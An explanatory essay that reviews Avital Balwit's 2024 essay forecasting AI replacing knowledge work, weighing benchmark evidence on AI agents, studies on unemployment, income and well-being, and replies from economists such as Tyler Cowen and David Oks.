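# Avital Balwit's "My Last Five Years of Work" and the debate it prompted

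## What the essay predicts, and how AI has advanced since

Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote *My Last Five Years of Work* in a personal capacity. The magazine Palladium published the essay on 17 May 2024. Balwit, then 25, forecasts that AI will soon overtake people at knowledge work, meaning paid work that consists mainly of reading, analysing, writing, calculating or coding. Balwit then spends most of the essay considering whether people could be happy without jobs if a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, working or not) or something like it covered their needs.

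The essay has had two titles. Alan D. Thompson, who writes a newsletter about AI, keeps an archived copy under the earlier one, *My last three years of work* (2024), and notes that the title later changed. That version opens with "These next three years might be the last few years that I work". Orianna Rosa Royle quoted the same figure in Fortune on 4 June 2024, in *25-year-old Anthropic employee says she may only have 3 years left* (2024). Palladium's page now has "five" in the title. Thompson gives neither a date nor a reason for the change, so it is weak evidence that Balwit grew more cautious. The number five was also in the text early on, since Royle's article reports that Balwit expected skilled manual workers to keep working for "much longer than five more years". Three years from publication is May 2027, and five years is May 2029.

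### What Balwit predicts

The essay's dated prediction is modest, covering only Balwit's own career and qualified by "might". A much bolder claim, with no date, comes later: "Essentially anything that a remote worker can do, AI will do better." Balwit also expects the field to "soon" reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially any cognitive task a person can. Press coverage combined these claims. Royle's headline explains the three years with the words "because AI will replace her", which is firmer than anything in the essay's opening. Because of the "might", the dated prediction would not be disproved if Balwit still had a job in June 2029, so the claim about remote workers is the one that evidence can support or undermine.

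Balwit's case for this prediction starts with how language models, the AI systems that produce text, have improved. She points to "scaling laws", the observation that these systems get predictably better with more computing power, more and better data, and better algorithms. In 2024 all three inputs were still growing. AI companies were building larger computer clusters, researchers in a young field kept finding easy improvements, and AI systems could generate some of the extra data. Balwit says the systems will keep getting better at least until the inputs run out.

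Balwit expects AI progress to come in jumps, and compares making a model to baking a cake. Developers mix the data and algorithms, bake the batter for several months, and then decorate the cake. The baking is pretraining, the long run on many computers that gives the model most of its ability, and the decoration adjusts its behaviour or sharpens a particular skill. On this view, when AI seems to have stalled, the next model is still being trained. That explanation is slightly too convenient, because it can excuse any pause between models. A run of new models no better than the old ones would count against the forecast, but test results since 2024 show no such run.

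Balwit argues that what matters economically is whether AI is better than the person who would otherwise do the task. She observes that many knowledge workers take comfort in the fact that AI has not written an award-winning book or patented an invention, but most people have not done those things either. Her test seems right, and it sets a much lower bar than prizes or patents. The bar can still be high, because the person who would otherwise do the task is often an experienced specialist who already knows the client and the files.

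Remote work goes first. Balwit names copywriting, tax preparation and customer service as already or soon heavily automated, and sees the beginnings in software development and contract law. Other work lasts longer, for different reasons:

- Electricians, plumbers, gardeners, hair stylists and jewellery makers depend on delicate, varied movement, and robotics lags well behind software.
- Medicine and the civil service have regulations that keep people involved, though Balwit expects fewer and fewer of them, working alongside AI.
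- Counsellors, doulas, babysitters, preschool teachers, priests and carers for the elderly offer a relationship with a human being, which customers may want even where AI could do the job better. Balwit reports that some people call these "nostalgic jobs".

### From better AI to fewer jobs

Even if all of that is correct, it does not follow that people will lose their jobs, and Balwit never argues that they would. She moves from AI doing tasks better to "the coming obsolescence of work" as though they were the same thing. Task automation means AI doing a piece of work that a person used to do, and a job can survive losing many such pieces. Job displacement means people losing jobs, or employers not hiring them, because AI does the work. Royle made the same leap in Fortune, where copywriting and tax preparation, which Balwit had called tasks, became "the jobs that AI will kill first".

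Even if AI can do the tasks in a job, it would replace the job only under further conditions. Employers would have to prefer a smaller staff to a larger output. The AI's work would have to stay cheap after paying someone to check it. The job also could not contain a bottleneck, a step that still needs people or time and so limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic, Balwit's employer, were working six times as many hours as employees, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) compares the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of people's comparative advantage, the work worth leaving to people even where AI is better at everything. Scaling laws do not show which grows faster, because that is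 a question about economies.

One passage is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Balwit allows that falling prices might let wages in the remaining occupations support most people "at roughly current labor force participation rates", which means that about as many people might work as do now. Yet the essay opens by describing a technology likely "to end employment as I know it". That phrase can't just mean that everyone will still work, but as carers and plumbers, because Balwit later finds comfort in a world where essentially no one works and so no one feels ashamed of not working. If most people kept working, the minority without jobs would be in much the same position as unemployed people today and would not have that comfort.

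### Coding and mathematics

Balwit conceded in 2024 that AI systems were not yet coding long sequences, or doing more than fairly basic mathematics, on their own. She considered this a more relevant objection than the one about prize-winning books, but it no longer holds. In September, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported on the website of the web-programming framework Ruby on Rails that they had tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 real Rails tasks. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The runs cost $75 in total.

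The median run took 5.4 minutes, so this hardly tests long sequences in machine time. The sequences are longer in human time, since the Center for AI Safety found in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that current models finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours. The concession about mathematics became outdated even faster, as AI systems were proving results by late 2026 that mathematicians had left open for decades.

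For both skills, unlike most paid work, a computer can often check the answer. Kelly Hong, Greg Burnham and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI give this as one reason why AI's test scores have run ahead of its economic effect. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), they write that test developers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models towards the tests. Testing Balwit's claim about remote workers requires giving AI ordinary commissions and judging the results by a customer's standard.

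### Freelance projects

The closest match is the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Mazeika et al. (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* because AI's good scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning left it unclear how much paid work AI could take over. Scale Labs makes a similar criticism of tests of isolated skills in *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

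The index consists of 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the average one 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Each project includes a client's brief, input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, plus photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without instructions for each step, gets the same brief. Human evaluators then compare the two results. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.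 This is very nearly Balwit's own standard, because the professional was paid to do the job.

At the launch in October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. In mid-June 2026 the record was 4.17%, or ten projects, and Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who heads security and policy research at Scale AI, expected no rapid improvement, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Within three weeks Import AI reported a score of 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, based on only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. The Center for AI Safety now puts the model's score at 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. In the newest ranking from Scale Labs, which includes models from autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 21.25% (51 projects), just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% (50).

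The best score has risen more than eightfold in about a year, but agents still fail at nearly four projects in five. People inclined to agree with Balwit will emphasise the rise, while sceptics will emphasise the failure rate. Sehwag's forecast is a reason not to rely too heavily on the current failure rate. The rise also needs careful interpretation, because the evaluators changed the agents' working conditions as well as the models. For the summer 2026 round they gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Some of the jump from 4.17% therefore came from better tools and working conditions, a source of progress that hardly features in the picture of the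 cake in the oven. This makes little difference to a freelancer competing with the agents, since the average project was worth $600, four times even the larger budget.

Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety judges that none of the three Fable 5 examples it displays would pass as finished work. On an architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and bare. Sehwag concluded in June that agents could do parts of a project but could not reliably understand the brief, complete every component and fit the components together.

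Fakes like the bathroom picture are also why the index still needs human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, where its overall rate matched the human verdicts. It was far too generous to newer models, scoring GPT-5.5 at 17.9% when people scored it at 6.25%, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks against human work, has a milder version of this problem. Its automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. A claim that AI has matched professionals is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing who or what graded the work.

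A popular way to forecast AI progress is to measure the longest task, in human working time, that a model can reliably complete, and then extend the trend. This works for coding but not on the Remote Labor Index, where agents do no worse on projects that took people longer. They can finish some digital art in minutes but fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly. A steady trend in coding is therefore weak evidence about when AI will be able to do "anything that a remote worker can do", and so about Balwit's timetable.

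The index's mix of projects also works against Balwit. It leans towards 3D design, architecture, video and audio, whereas the essay expects AI to take over reading, analysing and writing first. A low score on designing engagement rings therefore does not show that copywriters' jobs are safe. But the test also favours AI in one way, because every project comes with a written brief and ends with delivery, whereas much remote work involves working out what the brief should be and answering for the result afterwards.

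### Work to an employer's standard

Epoch AI has come closer to that kind of work by testing AI on its own staff's tasks. The project began when Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand parts of his job to AI. It failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Hong and colleagues expanded the project into a collection of tasks that Epoch's employees regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The AI has to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and graders hold its work to the standards they expect of a colleague.

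In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria. This doesn't mean they could do two thirds of a job, because a research plan that meets two thirds of its requirements may still need someone who knows the subject to find the missing third. In November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors to both leaders, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

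This is a fair test of Balwit's comparison because Epoch employs the people who would otherwise do the work, though it is one small organisation and its research tasks are probably harder than the average office job. With about five months left of the original three years, AI had not yet passed the test.

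## Can people be happy without work? The studies

Balwit accepts that unemployment today makes people "sadder, sicker, and more anxious", but doubts that the lack of work itself causes most of the harm. People who lose a job usually lose income too, and they often feel ashamed because they think they ought to be working and most people around them are. She hypothesizes that joblessness would hurt much less if everyone had an income and almost nobody worked.

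A third explanation, which the essay mentions early on and returns to only near the end, is that a job may give people things that neither money nor fellow unemployed people can replace, such as a timetable, colleagues and the sense that someone needs what they do. Balwit has good grounds for optimism if lost income and shame cause most of the harm, but a basic income would leave much of the harm in place if it comes from losing the work itself. Nobody has observed a society where joblessness is paid, permanent and nearly universal, so all the evidence comes from smaller or shorter losses of work.

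### A collapsed industry and closed factories

Simply comparing people with and without jobs is misleading because the two groups already differed, a problem called a selection effect. Ill people are more likely to lose their jobs and take longer to find new ones. Farré, Fasani and Mueller (2018), in *Feeling useless*, avoided this problem by studying the collapse of Spanish construction, because builders lost their work whether or not they were healthy. The industry had lost more than 60% of its jobs by 2013.

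The three economists divided the workforce into 204 groups by province, sex and age. They used each group's dependence on construction in 2000 to predict how much unemployment the crash would cause in that group. Between 2006 and 2011, health worsened most in the hardest-hit groups. For every 10 percentage points that the crash added to a group's unemployment rate, the share with a diagnosed mental disorder rose by 3 points, or about a third of the average, and the share not in good health rose by 3 points, or about 15%.

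The 15% and one-third figures are effects on a whole group when one in ten of its members loses work, but Balwit reports them as the effect of unemployment on an unemployed person. For the people who lost their jobs, the estimated increase in the chance of a mental disorder is about 30 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 58 points), but the essay clearly understates some of its own best evidence of harm.

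Spain is also informative because unemployed people had few jobs to move to. By 2012 nearly half of the unemployed had been out of work for at least a year, which makes this the closest to permanent job loss of the cases the essay discusses. After an ordinary factory closure, by contrast, the workers who most dread being jobless search hardest and soon find work. Farré and colleagues think this helps explain why some earlier studies found almost no effect on health while others found large increases in deaths.

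The survey answers also bear on shame. Losing work made people about 22 percentage points more likely to say they felt less useful than usual, and about 59 points more likely to say they felt under more strain. Reports of losing confidence or feeling worthless did not rise significantly. That pattern fits the loss of a role better than shame, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a moderate rise in either feeling. The Spanish case can't test the whole hypothesis, because the builders were short of money and most of the workforce still had jobs.

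Balwit's main pre-pandemic evidence on shame compares layoffs with plant closings. If shame matters, layoffs should hurt more, because they single people out, while a closing takes everyone's job at once. Brand, Levy and Gallo (2007) tested this in *Effects of Layoffs and Plant Closings on Depression Among Older Workers*. They tracked 4,692 Americans, aged 51 to 61 in 1992, until 1998 and counted their depressive symptoms on a scale from 0 to 8.

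Men who were laid off became significantly more depressed, while those whose plants closed did not, which fits the shame account. Among women, the pattern was reversed. In the sample as a whole, closings added 0.30 of a symptom and layoffs 0.20, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some non-white women may have lost jobs at firms that discriminated less, but they had too few cases to test the idea. The men's result is uncertain too, because only 107 men experienced a closing, and a real effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

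Balwit admits that the lack of a good explanation for the women "leaves something to be desired", but still concludes that shame plays a role. Other research doesn't support the comparison. *Job displacement and subjective well-being*, which uses American time-use data, reports that layoffs and closings were associated with similar falls in women's mood. A systematic review, *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, lists a study by Salm that used the same national survey as Brand and colleagues and found no link between business closures and depression. *Depressive symptoms as a cause and effect of job loss*, which uses Swedish data, however, reports that workers with no depression beforehand had more than three times the usual risk of major depression after losing a job to downsizing, and that the increase was larger for men.

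The results from plant closings and layoffs are too mixed to show much about the role of shame. Even a clear result would show little about a society where no one works, because workers from a closed plant still live among people with jobs.

### Paid to stay at home in 2020

The pandemic came closer to Balwit's scenario, since huge numbers of people stopped working at once, through no fault of their own, and governments paid many of them. *A Forced Vacation?* (Schieman, Mai and colleagues, 2022) surveyed Canadian workers shortly before or just as the lockdowns began, and again in April and May 2020. In April, the 309 people on temporary layoff reported slightly less distress than those still working, by 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by May. In interviews, many people described the layoff as a break, and they did not blame themselves because it was happening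 to everybody.

This fits the hypothesis well, but these people had been laid off only temporarily, and in April 80% of them thought it at least somewhat likely that they would go back. The analysis left out anyone who had stopped working for other reasons, so it provides little evidence about permanent job loss. The comparison group also had a very difficult spring, with some people risking infection at work and others suddenly working from home.

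Balwit reports that the laid-off workers' stress rose later in the pandemic. She suggests that either long unemployment differs from short unemployment or savings ran out, and notes that a basic income would prevent the latter. Schieman and colleagues give another possible reason the April gap disappeared: the layoffs had started to feel less temporary. Between April and May, the share of people who thought it "very likely" that they would return fell from 61% to 53%. If the break was pleasant because people expected to go back, we can learn little from the result about a world where there is no job to go back to.

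The evidence that money matters is stronger. *COVID-19 Employment Shocks and Safety Net Expansion*, by Schneider, Harknett and Gailliot, found that job loss damaged American service workers' health and well-being overall, but that unemployed workers whose benefits fully replaced their wages were no worse off than those still employed. Everyone in the study was living through the pandemic, when there was little shame in losing a job, so income probably explains much of the difference. A Belgian study by Lorant and others, also listed in *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, found that becoming poor or financially strained was associated with more depression, but becoming unemployed was not.

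Replacing income therefore seems to prevent much of the harm, at least for a while. It did not make the American workers better off than their employed peers, even though those peers had public-facing jobs at the height of a pandemic.

### Separating money, shame and the work itself

Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), which the essay leaves out, does more to distinguish the explanations. It used British surveys that followed the same people for years. Unemployed people, especially men, felt better when their spouse was also unemployed, or when more people in their household or region were. This directly supports the idea that joblessness hurts less when it is shared, but extrapolating from a region with high unemployment to a country where hardly anyone works is still a large step.

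*Changing Identity* (2014), by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, may be the best evidence for Balwit's view. They followed Germans into retirement and found that life satisfaction rose among those who had been unemployed for a long time, but hardly changed among those who retired from a job. The unemployed had no work to give up, so their days probably changed little, but nobody expected them to look for a job any more. If being called retired instead of unemployed can raise life satisfaction that much, social expectations must account for a substantial part of the misery of unemployment.

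The most serious evidence on the other side is *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), in which Hussam, Kelley, Lane and Zahra randomly offered Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh either paid work or the same amount of money without work, and compared both groups with a control group. Work improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than cash alone did. Most of those who had worked were willing to continue without pay.

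Joblessness was normal in the camp because Bangladesh largely barred the refugees from formal employment, so being without a job can't have set anyone apart much. Work still helped, even when people were given an income and those around them were jobless too. This is a real problem for the hypothesis, and Balwit doesn't answer it in the essay. But the refugees were also confined, very poor and often traumatised, with little else to do all day. People with money, freedom and somewhere to go might find substitutes for work that a camp does not offer. The job in the experiment was also short, so the results can't show how people adapt to decades without one.

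In a recent American trial, the research organisation OpenResearch gave low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with people who got a much smaller payment. Miller and colleagues report in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. Most recipients kept working and all knew the payments would end, so the trial can't show how people would feel living on a permanent income without a job. It does suggest that a basic income alone wouldn't make people happier for long.

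Together with the benefits research, this indicates that lost income and shame both cause harm, and that losing the work itself is a third cause, which Balwit underrates. It is unknown how large this third effect would be in a rich country.

### Free time and retirement

Balwit observes that working hours have fallen for 150 years and sees no reason why 40 hours a week should be ideal. That seems right, but an argument for shorter hours doesn't show that working zero hours would be better than working 20.

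Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, looked for a point where more free time stops helping. They used diaries from 21,736 Americans, who recorded how they had spent the previous day and rated their lives from 0 to 10. Well-being rose with the first two hours of free time a day, peaked between two and five hours, and then fell. The pattern also appeared among people who were not working, with an average of about seven free hours.

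Past about three and a half hours, each extra hour was associated with a drop of only 0.04 of a step, so the drop over ten more hours would be smaller than the gap of roughly 0.6 between married and unmarried people. The diaries also can't show which way causation runs, because people who are ill or depressed may spend more of the day watching television. In a separate survey of 13,639 workers, Sharif and colleagues found that the benefit of extra free time levelled off, with no significant decline.

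Balwit takes comfort from the further finding that the decline did not appear for time spent socially or productively. She overstates this when she says participants reported that no amount of such time would be too much. The researchers inferred the result from the diaries, and for productive leisure (mostly sport and exercise, plus hobbies) the "high" range in their test began at about 13 minutes a day. This is very little evidence about the effect of filling a whole week with it. The *UCLA Anderson Review* reports the researchers' warning that "entire days free" may leave people about as unhappy as having too little time.

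Retirement provides some evidence about life without work, but the results of the two main studies that Balwit cites conflict. Dave, Rashad and Spasojevic used American data from 1992 to 2005 and found that retirement increased difficulties with mobility and daily activities by 5–16% and illness by 5–6%, while mental health declined by 6–9%. The French GAZEL study followed about 15,000 people from seven years before retirement to seven years after. Retirement did not change their risk of major chronic disease, and it was associated with a substantial reduction in fatigue and depressive symptoms, particularly among people who were already chronically ill.

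The two results conflict less than they seem to. Dave and colleagues attribute the harm partly to less exercise and less company, and found it milder among people who were married, stayed active or kept working part-time. The GAZEL participants worked for France's national gas and electricity company, and conditions are favourable when people retire from a tiring job with a secure pension. Both studies suggest that the effects of retirement depend a great deal on what people leave and what they do next.

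Balwit thinks that automation could feel like retirement if nobody felt they ought to be working. The German evidence makes it plausible that people would then feel no more shame than retirees do. But retirees have usually had a career they can look back on as their contribution, and no study of retirement includes a 25-year-old who never starts one.

### Women, the gentry and the Culture

The essay's other comparisons are analogies more than evidence. Balwit notes that American women reported declining happiness between the 1970s and the 2000s, as more of them took jobs, but concedes that leaving those jobs might not make them happier. Women outside the labour market were also mostly raising children and running homes, which is work that other people depended on.

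The landed gentry are a better match for a life of paid leisure. They hunted, danced, wrote letters and seem to have been fine, though Balwit acknowledges that there is little data on their well-being. They also had high status and plenty of servants. If no one worked, people would have the gentry's leisure but not their status, because not working would no longer set anyone apart. Balwit suspects that some worry about unemployment is snobbery, a belief that only the rich can manage free time, and she may well be right.

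Her last example is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's science fiction novels, where machines satisfy every material want. Its citizens still have one desire that abundance can't meet, "the urge not to feel useless", and they deal with it by intervening in less advanced societies. A novel isn't evidence about real people, but Banks's phrase is close to what the Spanish surveys found among people who had lost their jobs. Balwit herself asks whether people would still turn to the stars if machines could do that better too.

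### Doing things badly on purpose

Balwit points out that people already do plenty of things that others do better. She dances ballet for joy, with no prospect of becoming a prima ballerina. She counsels friends, though a therapist would do it more skilfully, because it matters to them that it comes from her. She writes partly because she thinks it improves her, which she calls a reason of virtue. A well-known AI researcher told her that he was practising for life after AGI by taking up jiu-jitsu and surfing, though he isn't especially good at either.

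Relationships have the most support of these reasons. Sharif and colleagues found a steady positive link with well-being for only one kind of leisure, time spent with other people. Relationships could also meet the need to be useful, because a friend who wants your company can't get it from a better-qualified stranger. Joy has weaker support. The diaries suggest exercise and hobbies are good uses of free time, but they don't record whether people were good at them, or whether a hobby stays satisfying when there is no job to rest from. None of the studies tests virtue.

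Balwit's final answer is that AI itself could help people find purpose. She argues that AI systems capable enough to replace everyone at work should also be capable enough to help with this, provided that intelligence can solve the problem at all. She grants that this "may sound self-serving or wishful". She cites no study that supports it, and her argument depends mostly on that proviso. An AI system might give excellent advice on how to spend free time, but if people miss being needed, advice won't be enough, and they will have to find someone who needs them.

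## Replies from economists, commentators and sceptics

The articles that name Balwit's essay mostly report it without disputing it. The best objections come from economists and commentators who don't mention Balwit and were answering the general forecast that AI will end most jobs. The economist Tyler Cowen is a partial exception. He wrote a later essay with her, and has since argued against a timetable that some people at her company believe in.

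### The headlines

Fortune used "may" for the date in its headline but stated as certain that AI "will replace her". Balwit treated both as uncertain, writing that the technology she described would end employment only "should it arrive". Royle quotes that condition, but first tells readers that Balwit thinks anyone who disagrees is in denial. Balwit did call denial the "general reaction" among knowledge workers, but her complaint was that they dwell on the few things language models still do badly, which does not rule out better reasons for disagreeing.

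Business Insider's *Gen Z Anthropic worker fears AI may replace her job* (2024) appeared a day later and used "may" where Fortune had used "will". But "fears" is the wrong word for an essay that mostly gives reasons for hope. The technology site Xataka On called the essay an open letter about the risk that AI would replace its author. The summary under the title in Palladium, "Can we be happy without work?", is more accurate.

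Royle discusses happiness only at the end of the Fortune article, where he reports the essay's comparison with the landed gentry but omits the research on unemployment from the middle of the essay. He also cites a McKinsey estimate that nearly 12 million American workers might have to switch jobs by 2030, which is a forecast of people changing jobs rather than of jobs ending. A course at Aalborg University in Denmark, which sets the essay as required reading, covers the psychology and history as well as the forecast.

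### The essay with Cowen

On 12 May 2025 The Free Press published *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, by Cowen and Balwit. The post *How will AI change what it means to be human?* on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reproduces part of what Balwit wrote. In 2024 she had compared fast freelance writing to cutting ice from a frozen pond and called the skill "arguably obsolete", but a year later she dropped the "arguably". She used to write 2,000 words an hour. She said she still wrote better than Anthropic's model Claude, but it was far faster and she expected it to write better than her soon.

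Balwit is judging her own prose here, so this is a weak test of AI. But it is a good example of task automation without job displacement, because Claude easily did what used to make her feel "uniquely valuable" and she was still chief of staff.

Balwit argued in the original essay that people would go on counselling their friends because it matters who gives the advice. In another passage from 2025, she reported that she sometimes takes a difficult question to Claude instead of to her partner, and finds this "eerie and uncomfortable". This is awkward for the essay's optimistic half, because relationships were the best supported of her reasons for thinking people could be happy without work, and she describes AI taking over a small part of one.

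Cowen wrote that he was not personally worried, because he was 63 and had a tenured job, but that he asked himself every day how to stay relevant. Weiss (2025), in *Today at 4 p.m*, called the piece the most important essay The Free Press had ever run on AI, though she edited the publication and was advertising a livestream with the authors. Rainie (2025), in *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being*, was less enthusiastic. The research centre Rainie directs had asked scores of experts similar questions, and they disagreed about how far the change would be for the worse.

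### Slow institutions

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) argues that people will have to rebuild nearly every institution around AI, and will do it slowly. He says some people he knows at Anthropic expect the whole change within a year or two, which he calls "very, very, very wrong". He doesn't name them, and there is no reason to assume he meant Balwit, whose horizon was three to five years.

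His main evidence is that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He expects AI to spread faster, and it should, because electricity needed new wires everywhere, while AI reaches office workers through computers they already have. But factory owners also had to rearrange their buildings and working methods around electric motors, and businesses adopting AI face a similar task. A law firm can buy an AI system in an afternoon, but it takes much longer to decide who checks the system's work, who answers for its mistakes and what to charge clients.

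If Cowen is right, most knowledge workers will still have jobs in May 2029. His argument is weaker against Balwit's prediction about her own career, because an AI company can reorganise faster than a hospital or a ministry. But even at Anthropic, human attention had become the bottleneck by August 2026.

Bottlenecks delay change without preventing it, and Cowen thinks two thirds of the well-schooled professionals who prosper by following the rules are "toast" over 20 to 25 years. He means that they will lose pay and status, not that they will be unemployed. Someone who would have earned $1.5 million a year might instead manage a department in Houston for $300,000. He also mentions a think tank that advertised for one person to do the work of a whole think tank using AI agents. He still rejects the prediction of mass unemployment, and expects many new jobs in collecting data for AI, taking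 part in experiments and helping other countries adopt the technology.

Cowen also disagrees with the premise of Balwit's main question. She worries about how people will fill empty days, but he thinks people will be "drenched in meaning" for a long time, to the point of exhaustion. AI has made him work harder because he gains so much from learning to use it. He expects the extra leisure to come eventually, mostly as a longer retirement, and at 64 he doubts he will see it. His account fits an energetic professor better than a tax preparer whose clients have left, and he says little about how the tax preparer would move to a new job.

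### Jobs without wages

Since GPT-4 came out, Cowen has written fewer books and made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances as before. He is moving towards his comparative advantage. Economists often use the concept of comparative advantage to argue that people will keep jobs even if AI becomes better at everything than they are.

Suppose an AI can write 20 reports or make ten client calls with an hour of computing, while a person can write one report or make two calls in an hour. The AI is better at both. But if the person spends five hours making ten calls, that frees an hour of computing, which the AI can use to write 20 reports. The person could have written only five reports in that time. An employer with limited computing should therefore put the person on calls.

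What the person earns is another matter. No employer will pay more for a call than the AI would charge, so the price of computing sets a ceiling on the wage:

| | Computing at $1 an hour | Computing at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a report by AI | $0.05 | $10 |
| Cost of a call by AI | $0.10 | $20 |
| Most a person can earn per hour making calls | $0.20 | $40 |

Comparative advantage can keep people in work without protecting their wages. It holds in both columns, but only the second pays enough to live on. In the first, a 40-hour week pays at most $8, and any ordinary minimum wage would make the job illegal.

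In the optimists' favour, an hour's pay in either column buys four AI-written reports, when the person could have written only one in that time. Even on 20 cents an hour, the person can buy more of what AI makes than before. But people also need housing and food, which won't become cheap just because reports do. Balwit's hope that falling prices will keep wages sufficient therefore depends on AI lowering the cost of rent and groceries too.

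Computing could stay expensive if demand for AI's work grew faster than the supply of chips and electricity. That would protect wages for a while, but high prices encourage companies to build more data centres. If they can keep building, computing will gradually become cheaper and wages will lose that protection.

### Oks's optimism and the conditions for a collapse

The best-known recent version of the hopeful case comes from the writer David Oks. Daigle quotes its central passage in *Don’t trust the robots, even if they won’t steal your job*. Oks argues that the right comparison is between what people and AI produce together and what AI produces alone, and that it makes sense to keep people in the process as long as adding a person improves the result.

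Oks's test differs slightly from the example of the calls, where the person and the AI worked separately. It is also easier to pass than it sounds. A person who adds $5 of value an hour to the work on a legal contract might pass, but nobody could live on that wage.

Oks also makes Cowen's point about human bottlenecks, and adds that when things such as software become cheaper, people buy much more of them, which can keep workers busy. Another of Oks's arguments is that societies have always used their surplus to invent new jobs.

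The argument about bottlenecks is convincing for the next few years, but much less so for new companies that organise themselves around AI from the start. Demand also varies, since people may want almost unlimited software but few want more tax returns. Even where demand does grow, AI may do the extra work. Cheaper video production, for example, could lead to far more videos but fewer editors. The history of new jobs is real evidence, but workers who left farms and factories often moved into jobs that needed more thinking, and AI is now taking over that kind of work.

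Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), work out when wages would collapse. They divide work into tasks of different complexity, which machines take over from the simplest upwards. Automation lowers wages by pushing people into the remaining tasks, while the accumulation of capital, such as equipment and buildings, raises wages by making people more productive. Wages can rise for ever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces the accumulation of capital.

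Balwit's forecast of AGI implies that the limit exists and that AI will soon reach it. Her main exception is the "nostalgic" jobs, where customers want a human. Those jobs would survive, but displaced accountants and programmers would compete for them, and the customers would need incomes. Oks and Balwit therefore disagree less about economic theory than about whether AI will leave people enough to do. So far it has left them a great deal to do, judging by the freelance projects and office tasks that AI agents still fail.

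### Do AI companies gain from the warnings?

According to Fortune (2026), David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz calls the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" and "unhelpful marketing". It is reasonable to suspect that such forecasts are marketing. Anthropic sells AI to employers, who will pay more for it if they think it can replace staff, and investors will value the company more highly too. Balwit wrote in a personal capacity, but that doesn't remove the financial interest. She admits that she may sound "self-serving", but she is referring to her point about AI helping people to find purpose, not to her forecast.

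The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards makes a similar complaint in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*. She says the loudest predictions of a permanent "idle class" all come from the founders of AI companies. She also considers these predictions classist, because people who hardly noticed when factory workers lost their jobs now treat the loss of office jobs as the end of work.

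One reply is that the warnings make poor marketing to the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026), 70% of Americans in a March poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Gregory Conti, a Princeton political theorist writing in Compact, thinks the industry's leaders mean what they say, and that it is patronising to assume they misunderstand their own technology. Some people also keep making the prediction after leaving their companies. Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job* reports that Clara Shih, a senior executive who quit Meta, still expects AI to displace the first few rungs of the career ladder. However, she left to work on the problem, which gives her a different reason to think it is large.

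George has an interest as well, since his firm invests in AI and benefits if voters and legislators stay calm. Sam Altman of OpenAI recently offered reassurance too, saying he was "delighted" to be wrong about a jobs apocalypse, according to Cal Newport. Commercial motives can explain both warnings, which impress investors, and reassurances, which soothe the public, so they can't show which forecast is right. But they are a good reason to give Balwit's confidence little weight as evidence, and to judge the forecast by tests that AI companies don't control.

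### Who pays, and who decides

Balwit concedes that it "may feel like cheating" to assume that a basic income or other transfers will cover everyone's needs, and she acknowledges that no government has adopted a policy for this situation. The assumption is a legitimate way to isolate the question of whether people would be miserable without work even with plenty of money, which is worth knowing before anyone designs a tax.

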